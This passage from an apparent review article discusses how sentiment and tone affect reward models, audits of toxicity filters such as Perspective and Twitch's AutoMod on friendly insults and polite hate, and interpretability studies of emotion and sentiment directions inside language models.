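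Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original property, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review started with a vowel again but had no errors, and its reward was also −5.6. The difference was now zero, as it should be. For a positive text y, the effect of positive sentiment on the reward R is:

effect = R(second rewrite, positive again) − R(first rewrite, negative)

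The researchers average this difference over many texts. On real reward models, they found a larger effect of sentiment with this method than by comparing the scores of positive and negative texts.

The method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the tone. The first assumption could fail if, for example, angry rewrites are usually shorter than cheerful ones. Tahmasebi and colleagues' comparison of three rewrites has the same weakness. They also rewrote their positive, negative and neutral versions in a neutral tone, and LLaMA's F-scores stayed within two points of its score on the first neutral versions. This suggests that neutralisation left little trace of an article's earlier tone, but it doesn't rule out differences in length or style between emotional and neutral versions.

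In Zhou and colleagues' study, making the worse answer longer reversed more correct choices than making it emotional did for 17 of the 18 judges and reward models. But judges usually favour longer answers, so added length is unlikely to explain why the judges in Ye and colleagues' study favoured answers less after they were made emotional. A change in formality is a more plausible explanation, because angry answers are often also casual. Neutral rewrites of the same answers would have helped separate the effect of emotion from that of rewriting.

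Factual changes are harder to correct for, because a fact can change when the tone is changed and change back when the tone is restored. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data said that a degree in criminal justice is "able to" prepare students for certain work. The negative rewrite changed this to "unable to", and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the positive claim, and the reward rose to 0.109. Comparing the two rewrites would attribute the whole difference in reward to sentiment, although they also make opposite claims about the degree.

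## Audits of toxicity filters on friendly insults and polite hostility

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect the filters that decide which posts appear online, but researchers can still audit a filter by sending it texts and comparing its scores or decisions with what the writers meant. A filter that relies on the emotional tone of individual words is likely to block friendly insults, such as "You lucky bastard, you got the upgrade!", and let through hostility expressed in polite words.

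### Drag queens and white nationalists

Many audits tested Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as *The New York Times* built it into their comment systems. A user sends Perspective a short text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make people leave a discussion.

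In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. Perspective rated a considerable number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Comparing accounts doesn't prove that Perspective misjudged any particular tweet, because a white nationalist may mostly post about football and a drag queen may sometimes insult people in earnest. The researchers therefore also analysed the tweets themselves, and found that Perspective didn't detect when usually offensive words had a different meaning among LGBTQ speakers. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) reports that they also found racist tweets with low toxicity scores.

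One of the drag queens' tweets reads, "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." "Proud" and "love" are sincere, and "bitch" is the only word that could suggest hostility. A reader who knows how drag queens talk to each other will take it as affectionate.

Among drag queens, mock impoliteness shows closeness and also prepares people for real attacks, since the insults and slurs are often the same ones that hostile strangers use. Díaz and colleagues draw on earlier research that describes this as "building a thick skin". They compare it to how the Greek philosopher Diogenes rolled in hot sand and embraced snow-covered statues to harden himself. A filter that blocks such exchanges could therefore remove something that helps people cope with abuse.

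Friendly insults depend on both sides recognising them as friendly. Someone new to the drag community may mistake an insult for malice, and some members don't take part at all. On a public platform, a tweet meant for friends also reaches strangers who don't know the convention.

Perspective's training labels may have made the problem worse. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave. But Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic for either reason alone. An annotator who saw "So proud of this bitch" without context could reasonably have called it rude, even if nobody would have left the conversation. A model trained on such labels would be reproducing its annotators' judgements when it flagged the tweet.

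### Harmless swearing in SASS

Jigsaw described a new version of Perspective in 2022. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested it with SASS, a set of 250 short texts they had written. Eight of its ten categories contain harmful texts with few obvious warning signs, such as blackmail, stereotyping and sarcasm. The other two contain harmless texts, and one of these is meant to cause false alarms. The table shows Perspective's percentage scores for some of the texts.

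| Text | Researchers' category | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave." | Harmless, likely false alarm | 67.2 |
| "We don't admit people from your race in this forum." | Exclusion | 35.8 |
| "Their hair is so long, it's almost touching the ground." | Neutral | 16.7 |
| "You shouldn't think that way." | Gaslighting | 11.3 |
| "No one should live without water, electricity and schooling. Except for poor people." | Sarcasm | 10.8 |

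The remark about surfing scored almost twice as high for toxicity as the racist exclusion. Changing the cutoff can't correct this, because any cutoff low enough to flag the racist exclusion also flags the surfing remark.

Eighteen of the harmless texts contain swear words, and Perspective rated all of them as toxic. Piedras and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, after showing it a few labelled examples. It called 15 of the 18 (83%) toxic. Overall, Perspective caught 5% of the texts that the researchers considered toxic. GPT-3 caught 52%, which is lower than the rate at which it flagged harmless swearing.

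Perspective's results partly reflect how the researchers chose the texts. In each category, they checked 15 of the 25 texts against Perspective while writing them. For the harmful categories, they kept only texts that it scored below 50%, and they presumably did the reverse for false alarms. Perspective flagged 18 texts with swear words, so the researchers had not tested at least three of them beforehand. The GPT-3 result is more informative, because nobody had chosen the texts to make GPT-3 fail.

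The three researchers also set the correct answers by averaging their own ratings, and some of these answers are debatable. "You shouldn't think that way" could be part of prolonged manipulation, or it could just as easily be kind advice to a friend who feels worthless. A filter that receives only the sentence can't distinguish the two, so its low score isn't clearly a mistake.

Piedras and colleagues cite an earlier test that gives more direct evidence about swear words. When Gröndahl and colleagues added the F-word to "You are great", the toxicity score from an older version of Perspective rose from 0.03 to 0.82, even though the edit made the compliment more emphatic without making it hostile.

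### Hateful and harmless messages on Twitch

Twitch is a platform for live video, where viewers comment in a text chat. Its moderation tool, AutoMod, holds back suspicious messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Streamers can choose from several levels of strictness for each kind of content.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited Twitch's AutoMod on streams that only the research team could see. One bot posted messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back. The researchers used more than 107,000 comments from four collections. Including repeats and extra tests, they sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team created 30 accounts.

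The collections differ in how openly they express hate:

- SBIC contains social media posts. For the main test, the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive.
- DynaHate contains texts that trained annotators wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers.
- ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups by the language model GPT-3. The hateful ones mostly convey hate indirectly.
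- The Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) contains tweets from hate communities and their followers, many of which rely on stereotypes or coded language.

Shukla and colleagues set AutoMod's four filters for discrimination and slurs to their strictest level. The table gives the percentage of messages blocked. The last column comes from the published rates for harmless messages that got through.

| Collection | Hateful messages | Harmless messages |
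|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19 | 9 |
| DynaHate | 41 | 41 |
| ToxiGen | 7 | 2 |
| IHC | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 22 | 16 |

AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages overall. On DynaHate, it blocked hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so its decisions were no help in telling them apart. Its low false-alarm rates on ToxiGen and IHC are weak evidence of accuracy, because it blocked very few messages of any kind in those two collections.

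The researchers suspected that AutoMod was mainly reacting to swear words, so they used the language model Llama 3.3 to look for swearing in the messages that AutoMod got wrong. Llama 3.3 found no swearing in 89.8% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed, but found it in nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod blocked.

These percentages are consistent with the suspicion but don't confirm it, because the researchers did not report how common swearing was in the messages AutoMod got right. If 70% of all harmless DynaHate messages contained a swear word, a rate of 73% among the blocked ones would be unremarkable.

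Shukla and colleagues got stronger evidence by editing 110 offensive SBIC posts that AutoMod had missed. They replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups, such as the n-word for "Black people", and AutoMod then blocked all 110. The originals included a joke about Black people being in jail, so AutoMod should have blocked them too.

This result may partly reflect a list of banned words. Some messages in the audit disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and the n-word was very common among them. The researchers think Twitch removes messages containing certain words at this earlier stage. Users lose the message either way, but a fixed list can't have learned a shortcut from training data.

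Disguising offensive words, by contrast, got most sentences past AutoMod. GPT-4o wrote sentences for each of 50 sensitive words or phrases, first spelled normally and then in altered forms. AutoMod blocked every sentence with the normal spelling, but only 42% of those with misspellings such as "bittch", 20% of those with added punctuation, and 4% of those with asterisks in place of letters. People can easily read most of these forms, so anyone determined to insult others can get around the filter. GPT-4o wrote a separate sentence for each version, so the wording around the phrases may also have varied.

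### Harmless uses of sensitive words

Twitch's rules allow some otherwise banned words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" if the intent is clear. To test whether Twitch's AutoMod filter follows this rule, Shukla and colleagues picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and asked GPT-4o to use each one in positive, educational or neutral sentences. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting called "Some Filtering" and 98.5% at the strictest setting.

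These rates are far higher than the 16% for harmless messages in general because the researchers chose phrases that were likely to be filtered by mistake. The rates show how AutoMod treats such phrases, but not how often it filters out ordinary viewers' harmless messages.

One of the sentences was "We are a group of strong independent bitches and we get things done." Another was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way", which contains no insult. If AutoMod reacted only to swearing, it should rarely block sentences like the second, so it probably also reacts to the names of groups.

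On IHC, moving from "Some Filtering" to the maximum setting raised the share of hateful messages blocked only from 6.3% to 6.4%. For a streamer whose viewers often use sensitive words in a friendly way, the maximum would block more harmless messages while catching almost no additional hate.

AutoMod also seems to classify each message separately. When the researchers sent 100 hateful messages, it blocked 35, and it blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. But a random harmless message is no reason to reinterpret the next one, so a better test would put "you absolute idiot" after several friendly messages between two regular viewers and, separately, after a quarrel.

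### Language models as moderators

Jigsaw will keep Perspective active until 31 December 2026 and then shut it down, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. It won't help users move to another service.

Some forums are turning to general language models. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, one contributor recommends the AI post-sorting feature in the forum software Discourse, which can be adapted to each community. A forum owner replies that the model Gemini Flash 2.0 had not been good enough for their community.

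Shukla and colleagues gave seven language models Twitch's rules and a sample of 10,000 messages, half of them hateful, and report that leading models caught more of the hate than AutoMod did. A model that catches more hate may still flag friendly insults. On SASS, GPT-3 caught about ten times as much toxicity as Perspective but still flagged most of the harmless swearing. Newer models may well do better, but a test on general hate speech can't show this, because few of the harmless texts are likely to be banter.

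Specialised commercial services have had the same weaknesses as AutoMod. Shukla and colleagues describe a parallel audit of several moderation services, most of which missed too much implicit hate and blocked too many reclaimed slurs, educational remarks and replies that objected to hate. The services also often relied on group names, such as "black".

Hartmann and colleagues call Detoxify the most used open alternative to Perspective. Its developers warn that it rates swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". They trained it on data that Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, had published for competitions, so Detoxify may make many of the same errors as Perspective.

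Other open models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take the moderation policy as part of the prompt. A forum for drag performers could include a rule that members may insult each other in fun, which Perspective could not take into account. The model would still have to work out whether a particular insult was in fun, without knowing who the two people are.

Perspective may also have influenced the models that replace it. Google and DeepMind used it to filter toxic text out of their language models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such filtering disproportionately removes LGBTQ content, reclaimed slurs and African-American English, which makes the models worse at handling text by or about these communities. If they are right, a newer model could misclassify a drag queen's joke partly because an older filter misclassified many similar ones.

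### Profanity as a moderation signal

Operators have good reasons to check for swear words. In the abuse data that Yin and Zubiaga examined, annotators had labelled most tweets containing a listed swear word or slur as offensive or abusive, but few of the tweets without one. Checking is also fast, which matters in a live chat.

Blocking friendly swearing can also be a deliberate policy, since a newspaper or a children's streamer may not want any swearing at all. In that case, blocking "So proud of this bitch" is correct, and the only mistake is calling the tweet toxic. But AutoMod has a separate profanity filter for streamers who want a family-friendly chat. A no-swearing policy therefore does little to excuse the false alarms in the Twitch audit, which came from the filters for discrimination and slurs.

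Operators trying to stop abuse often lack the information to filter more accurately. Díaz and colleagues note that even a human annotator may be unable to distinguish mock impoliteness from real rudeness without context. Mutual agreement between speakers isn't a sufficient test, since two homophobes might happily exchange slurs about gay people. Díaz and colleagues would also ask what the language is for and whether it harms anyone, including other readers.

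Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to account for who is speaking, whom they are targeting and what came before. They acknowledge that this means storing more personal data, often about people who are least able to bear the risk. A platform that recorded which users were gay in order to interpret their jokes would put those users in new danger.

Readers also differ in what they want removed. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic, as were people who had experienced harassment. So the communities whose banter is wrongly flagged also include many people who may want stricter filtering. Tuning classifiers to individual preferences improved their accuracy by 86% on average. This helps with comments that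 people read differently, but it predicts how a reader will react and doesn't identify what the writer meant.

Any filter must also balance misses against false alarms. In a chat with 100,000 messages, 2,000 of them hateful, AutoMod's rates for SBIC would lead it to block 380 hateful messages and 8,820 harmless ones, so 96% of what it blocked would be harmless. The share of hateful messages is invented, and ordinary chat may cause fewer false alarms than SBIC, but when most messages are harmless, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. AutoMod only holds messages for review, so a moderator can release them, but in a fast-moving chat a joke that appears five minutes late is almost useless.

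A filter with a higher cutoff would raise fewer of these false alarms but miss more hate. This tradeoff is unavoidable when hostile and friendly messages receive similar scores. Scoring friendly swearing above polite racism is a separate fault, and changing the cutoff can't fix it, because any cutoff that catches the racism also flags the swearing.

Swear words therefore seem useful for choosing which messages a person should review first and for enforcing an explicit ban on swearing, but they are a poor basis for automatically removing messages as abusive. People who intend harm can avoid swear words or disguise the spelling, while friends who are joking have no reason to.

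### Separating insults, identity terms and dialect

Drag queens' tweets can contain swear words, reclaimed slurs, words for sexual orientation and queer slang, any of which could raise a toxicity score. Dias Oliva and colleagues' comparison of accounts can't separate the effects of these kinds of words because they occur together.

USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports Dorn's finding that tweets by non-binary users were more likely to be wrongly classified as toxic. The researchers think the algorithms mistake common language in queer communities for abuse. Like other comparisons between groups, however, this one doesn't show which part of that language is responsible.

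*The Google Perspective API and minority discrimination*, an online analysis of tweets about four social movements, examined individual words. "Vagina" appeared 55 times in one set of tweets, 51 of them in tweets that Perspective scored above 0.7. The word is anatomical, not evaluative, so it may raise the score by itself, unless those tweets also tended to contain swearing. Among the 100 highest-scoring tweets for each movement, between 42% and 74% supported the movement. These percentages measure stance rather than false alarms, because a tweet can support a movement and still viciously insult its opponents.

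Edits to single sentences separate the causes better. "You are great" contains no identity term or dialect, so the jump in its score after Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word must come from that word. "I am a gay man" contains no insult, yet Jigsaw found in early tests that Perspective scored it as toxic. Both causes therefore affected early versions of Perspective. Ravuru and Srivastava edited one pattern at a time, and their results suggest the same about a classifier they trained themselves.

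The SASS texts with swear words come close to this standard. The surfing example mentions no group, but the researchers did not score the same sentence without "freaking". The slur swaps on Twitch are less useful because a slur both insults people and names their group. A clearer test would compare "strong independent women" with "strong independent bitches" in the same sentence, then make a similar swap in a sentence that mentions no group.

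Dialect is harder to isolate because it affects many words at once. Some speakers of African-American English use the n-word roughly as others use "bro". Replacing the n-word removes both a slur and a feature of the dialect. Rewriting the whole text in standard English may change its tone as well as its dialect.

Editing comments can't show why a filter learned to react to a feature. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective might flag dialect because of who the annotators were, what instructions they received, or which texts they saw. Jigsaw did not document the annotators or the labelling process well enough for outsiders to tell.

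Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A tweet's score from 2021 may therefore differ from its score today. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can still study them after the shutdown. But after 2026 nobody will be able to score a new text, such as a drag queen's tweet with one word changed, unless Jigsaw releases the model, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to do.

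## Measurements inside language models: word sentiment and meaning in context

A language model that labels the airport post positive may not have detected that the writer is annoyed, in which case it needs better training or more context. Or it may have detected the annoyance internally but still based its answer on "great" and "love", in which case a different prompt or a small correction to the output might be enough. These two failures are hard to tell apart from the model's answers alone. Researchers with access to the model can also measure and alter the calculations that lead to an answer.

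### Directions in a model's activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. It updates these numbers in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, a token's activations can change depending on the tokens before it, so "love" can have different activations after "I just" than after "I don't". The model uses the last layer's activations to predict the next token, which is the sentiment label when the prompt asks for one.

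To find sentiment in the activations, researchers often average them over positive texts, average them over negative texts, and subtract:

v = (mean for positive texts) − (mean for negative texts)

The difference, v, points from the negative average to the positive one. Suppose a model used only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for positive texts and (1, 5) for negative ones. Then v would be (3, −4), which has a length of 5.

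Projection measures how far a text's activations, h, lie along this direction:

score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A text with activations (4, 2) has a score of (12 − 8)/5, or 0.8. The positive average has a score of 1.6 and the negative average −3.4, so this text's score is closer to the positive average. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from such scores or from the full activations.

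Two interventions test whether a direction affects the output. Steering adds some amount, c, of the direction, and ablation removes whatever the text already has of it:

steering: h′ = h + c × v/‖v‖

ablation: h′ = h − score × v/‖v‖

Steering the example text with c = −2 gives (2.8, 3.6), which has a score of −1.2. Ablation gives (3.52, 2.64), which has a score of 0. The model then continues from the altered numbers, and the researchers check whether its answer changes. Importance scores, by contrast, divide a prediction among the input words and don't measure the steps between input and prediction.

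### A sentiment direction in GPT-2

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in small open models. They filled a template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with positive or negative words and recorded the activations at the adjectives. They calculated the direction in five ways, including the difference of means. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods gave similar directions.

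The researchers then tested negation with 27 examples such as "Don't doubt it", comparing the negated word's sentiment score in the first and tenth layers. With the difference-of-means direction, the sentiment reversed in 24 examples (89%). A word like "doubt" started out negative and became positive. Even this small model from 2019 therefore adjusted a word's sentiment to its context.

The researchers also tested film reviews that another model, Pythia-2.8b, had classified correctly. When they removed the direction from every token in every layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

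Removing the direction only at the commas still caused an 18-point drop, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model had apparently stored the sentiment of the preceding words at the commas and used it later. This could lead a model to misread the airport post. These models process text from left to right, so sentiment stored at the first comma in "Great, another delay" can reflect only "great".

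Negation is also easier than irony, because a word such as "not" or "don't" announces it. The airport post contains no such word.

### Early and late layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. They call the resulting directions emotion vectors.

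The vectors differed mainly in valence. Their positions along this main axis correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models and found correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83.

To find out where in the model context has its effect, Sofroniew and colleagues used pairs of prompts that were almost identical:

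- In the negation test, a user either reports feeling an emotion or reports not feeling it. At the emotion word, both versions had similar scores for that emotion in the early layers. By the late layers, the score in the negated version had dropped to nearly zero.
- In the anniversary test, a user says that things have been really "good" or really "hard" in their marriage, then describes a big party in exactly the same words. The early layers differed mostly at "good" and "hard". In the description of the party, they hardly differed, but the late layers still had a higher "happy" score in the good version.
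- In the painkiller test, a user feels "really great" after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for more. The larger dose is life-threatening. The early layers showed no clear difference, while the late layers had a higher "terrified" score for the larger dose.

The researchers conclude that early layers encode the valence of individual words regardless of context, and that later layers combine this valence with the context. If this also holds for the airport post, a positive score for "love" in an early layer does not indicate a mistake, because later layers may still correct it.

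The painkiller test is most similar to the airport post because it combines cheerful words with a bad situation, but the user really does feel great. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the "terrified" score as an assessment of the danger, not of the user's mood. The test therefore shows that Claude takes the situation into account, but not whether it can tell when a writer means the opposite of what they say.

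They also trained a probe to identify emotions that a speaker feels but doesn't show, which is closer to what sarcasm requires. In test dialogues where characters hid their feelings, it identified the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases. But on ordinary documents its scores were low, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

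### Emotion, situation or vocabulary

An emotion vector may represent the kind of situation in which people feel an emotion, rather than the emotion itself. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't distinguish the two. On this view, the "terrified" score could simply indicate that the text describes an overdose. The distinction matters for reading tone because sarcastic and sincere remarks can be about the same situation.

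A vector may also track vocabulary. Keeman (2026) points out in *AIPsy-Affect* that a probe responding to "I am furious" may have detected anger or only the word "furious". Keeman therefore wrote 192 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, and a neutral version of each. In one, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent. An existing emotion classifier detected more emotion in the emotional scenes than in the neutral ones, but it named the right emotion in only 5.2% of the emotional scenes. It was right on 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words.

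Probes on language models did better. In an earlier study with 96 such scenes, they perfectly separated emotional from neutral versions in all six models tested, so the probes can't have relied on emotion words alone.

But leaving out emotion words doesn't remove every clue, because stories about grief share other words too. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it usually appears with. Averaging these lists over a story ignores word order and context, much as a bag-of-words model does. The averages were still enough to recognise twelve emotions in stories written under Anthropic's instruction not to name them. A story about a given emotion scored higher for that emotion than a story about another emotion in 84–88% of comparisons.

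A probe can therefore succeed on such stories even if the model does little more than register which words occur. This objection applies much less to the painkiller test, because changing a 1 to an 8 would hardly affect an average of fixed word vectors.

### Two hundred sarcastic remarks

In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested sarcasm directly as part of a project to control a robot's face from a language model's activations. They built a valence direction from the numbers that Qwen2.5-0.5B uses to choose its output words, averaging them over 50 very positive words and over 50 very negative words and taking the difference between the two averages. They scaled the scores to run from −1 to 1.

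They then wrote 200 sets of three texts based on iSarcasmEval's pairs of sarcastic and literal remarks. Each text has a sentence of context followed by a quotation, as in this invented set:

| Version | Context | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic (S) | The airline cancelled her flight again. | "Well, this is great." |
| Sincere (P) | The airline gave her a free upgrade. | "Well, this is great." |
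| Literal (N) | The airline cancelled her flight again. | "Well, this is awful." |

At the end of the text, the average valence was 0.19 lower in the sarcastic version than in the sincere one, although the quotations were identical. At the main positive word, such as "great", it was 0.22 lower. The sarcastic and literal versions had similar scores, with 81.5% of pairs less than 0.15 apart. Llama-3.2-3B showed similar differences between the sarcastic and sincere versions.

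Liu and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the situation and not just the words. The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that either model detected the sarcasm. In Anthropic's anniversary test, bad news lowered the "happy" score for a sincere description of a party. A cancelled flight could lower the score for "great" in the same way, even if the model didn't detect the sarcasm.

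The similarity between the sarcastic and literal versions is inconclusive, because they share the same bad news. If the score is just the sum of a large effect from the context and a small one from the quotation, S will be well below P and close to N, as the researchers found. The limit of 0.15 is also generous, since it is almost as large as the 0.19 difference they treat as meaningful.

A fourth version, Q, would help. It would combine the good context with the negative quotation: the airline gave her a free upgrade, and she said, "Well, this is awful." The researchers could then calculate:

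interaction = (S − N) − (P − Q)

If the two effects add up, "great" raises the score by the same amount in both contexts, and the interaction is zero. The interaction is negative if "great" raises the score less after bad news.

Even a negative interaction could occur because the model discounts all praise after bad news. A stricter test would keep the bad news but make the praise sincere, for example by adding that the passenger is a plane spotter who was hoping for more time at the airport. The score for "great" should then rise again.

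### Removing emotion directions from Qwen

None of these results shows whether a model uses emotional information when someone asks it for a sentiment label. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested this in two Qwen2.5 models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. They took 7,417 comments that people had labelled with one of eight emotions: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. For each emotion, they subtracted the average of the other seven emotions' means from its own mean:

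v_e = μ_e − (1/7) × (sum of the other seven means)

Projecting a tweet's activations onto the eight directions gives eight scores. The researchers trained a probe to predict from these scores alone whether a tweet was positive or negative. The table compares the probe's accuracy on 6,347 tweets (in percent) with that of the models' own answers and of probes trained on other information.

| Source of the label | 0.5B model | 3B model |
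|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 85.88 | 89.81 |
| Probe on eight emotion scores | 88.66 | 90.70 |
| Probe on random directions | 53.11 | 54.22 |
| Probe on all activations | 91.70 | 93.46 |

The emotion scores contain most of the sentiment information that a probe can find, and the probes that used them were slightly more accurate than the models. The models may therefore not have used all the information in their activations. But the probes had the advantage of being trained on almost 25,000 labelled tweets, so they could learn how this dataset's annotators used the labels.

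Another experiment supports both explanations. Combining the eight scores with the smaller model's own preference for "positive" or "negative" raised accuracy on tweets from 85.88% to 92.14%. The same combination, still trained on tweets, raised accuracy on Amazon reviews only from 92.13% to 92.65%. For the larger model, adding the emotion scores lowered accuracy on the reviews by 0.30 points compared with a correction based only on the model's preference.

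To test whether the models depend on the emotion directions, the researchers removed them from the tweet's tokens at one middle layer. On a sample of 600 tweets, this lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 87.17% to 77.83% and the larger one's from 87.50% to 77.83%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

This comparison is unfair, however, because a model's activations lie much more along the emotion directions than along random ones. Removing the emotion directions therefore changes the activations more, and a larger change may do more damage regardless of which directions are removed. In the smaller model, removing the emotion directions changed the activations by 4.66% of their squared length, compared with 0.77% for random directions. In the larger model, the figures were 8.10% and 0.35%.

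The researchers therefore removed only a fraction, β, of the emotion component, chosen separately for each tweet so that the disturbance was as large as with random directions:

h′ = h − β × (the part of h that lies along the emotion directions)

| Removed from the tweets | 0.5B model, accuracy | 3B model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.17 | 87.50 |
| Random directions | 86.39 | 87.04 |
| Emotion directions, matched | 84.00 | 85.94 |
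| Emotion directions, in full | 77.83 | 77.83 |

With matched disturbances, removing the emotion directions lowered scores on tweets by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions. All four tweet effects, including those for versions of the directions with neutral patterns removed, remained significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for studies that make several comparisons. A second correction method left the larger model's results uncertain. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and no effects remained significant after the Holm correction.

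These small losses do not prove that the models hardly use emotion, because most of the emotion component stayed in place. The size of the disturbance grows with the square of β, so the average figures imply a β of about √(0.77/4.66), or 0.41, for the smaller model and √(0.35/8.10), or 0.21, for the larger one. That leaves roughly 60% of the component in the smaller model and 80% in the larger. The full removal is a stronger test of dependence, but part of its effect may come from the larger disturbance.

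After the full removal, both models also stayed well above the 50% accuracy that guessing would give. They may have used other information in the tweet's activations, or earlier layers may already have copied the sentiment to tokens after the tweet, which the researchers left unchanged.

It is also unclear whether the effect is specific to emotion. The emotion directions together contained 57–59% of a direction calculated from positive and negative tweets, so removing them also removed a good deal of plain positive–negative polarity.

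Steering had clearer effects. The researchers combined the emotion directions into a single valence direction and removed patterns common in neutral text from it. Adding this direction to the activations shifted the models' preference between the two labels about twice as far as the strongest of 50 random directions did. But a model can respond to steering along a direction that it rarely relies on. Even if its activations contain enough emotional information to predict the right label nine times out of ten, the model may not use that information to choose its answer.

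### Encoded and used information

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) appears to show a much stronger dependence, but it measured the accuracy of separate classifiers, not of the models' own answers. Radwan trained a classifier on the unaltered activations of each of three models, then removed a single valence direction from the models. The classifiers' accuracy on film reviews fell by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. A classifier that relies on a direction will do worse when that direction is removed, whatever the model itself would have answered. The largest drop was in a Qwen model, yet Radwan found that adding the direction had no reliable effect on the sentiment of text written by Qwen models.

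*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model made almost no use of the sentiment information it encoded when predicting the next word. The researchers broke down the calculations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into simpler features and traced which ones contributed to a probe's sentiment score for a film review and which contributed to the model's next-word prediction. Removing about 200 features that contributed only to the sentiment score lowered it from 28.31 to −12.11 but never changed the predicted word. Removing about 400 features that contributed only to the next-word prediction changed the word every time and left the sentiment score almost unchanged at 28.70.

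The separation is this clean partly because the researchers chose each group of features for contributing to one outcome and not the other. About 170 features contributed to both, and removing them reduced the sentiment score to almost zero and changed the predicted word in 30% of cases. Predicting how a review continues also differs from classifying it, so the same model might depend more on the sentiment features when asked for a label.

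The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks information because a probe doesn't detect it. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Du, Shi and colleagues wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events in different tones, such as formal or casual, and for different audiences, such as children or specialists. In three models, the average difference between positive and negative versions pointed in nearly the same direction for every group of texts. But for an individual pair, this shared direction typically accounted for only 17–30% of the squared difference. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience. The study didn't include a sarcastic tone, but its results suggest that a single sentiment score could miss much of what a model encodes about sarcasm.

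Pairs of sarcastic and literal texts like those in iSarcasmEval could show more directly whether a model fails to encode a sarcastic complaint or encodes it without using it. Researchers could select the pairs in which the model labels the literal version negative but the sarcastic one positive, then apply a probe trained only on sincere texts. If the probe classified the sarcastic version as negative in the late layers, the model would probably have encoded the complaint without using it in its answer. Researchers could check this by steering the model's activations for the sarcastic version further in the negative direction and seeing whether the answer changed. If the probe also classified the sarcastic version as positive, the model might have failed to encode the complaint, or it might have encoded it in a direction the probe had not learned.
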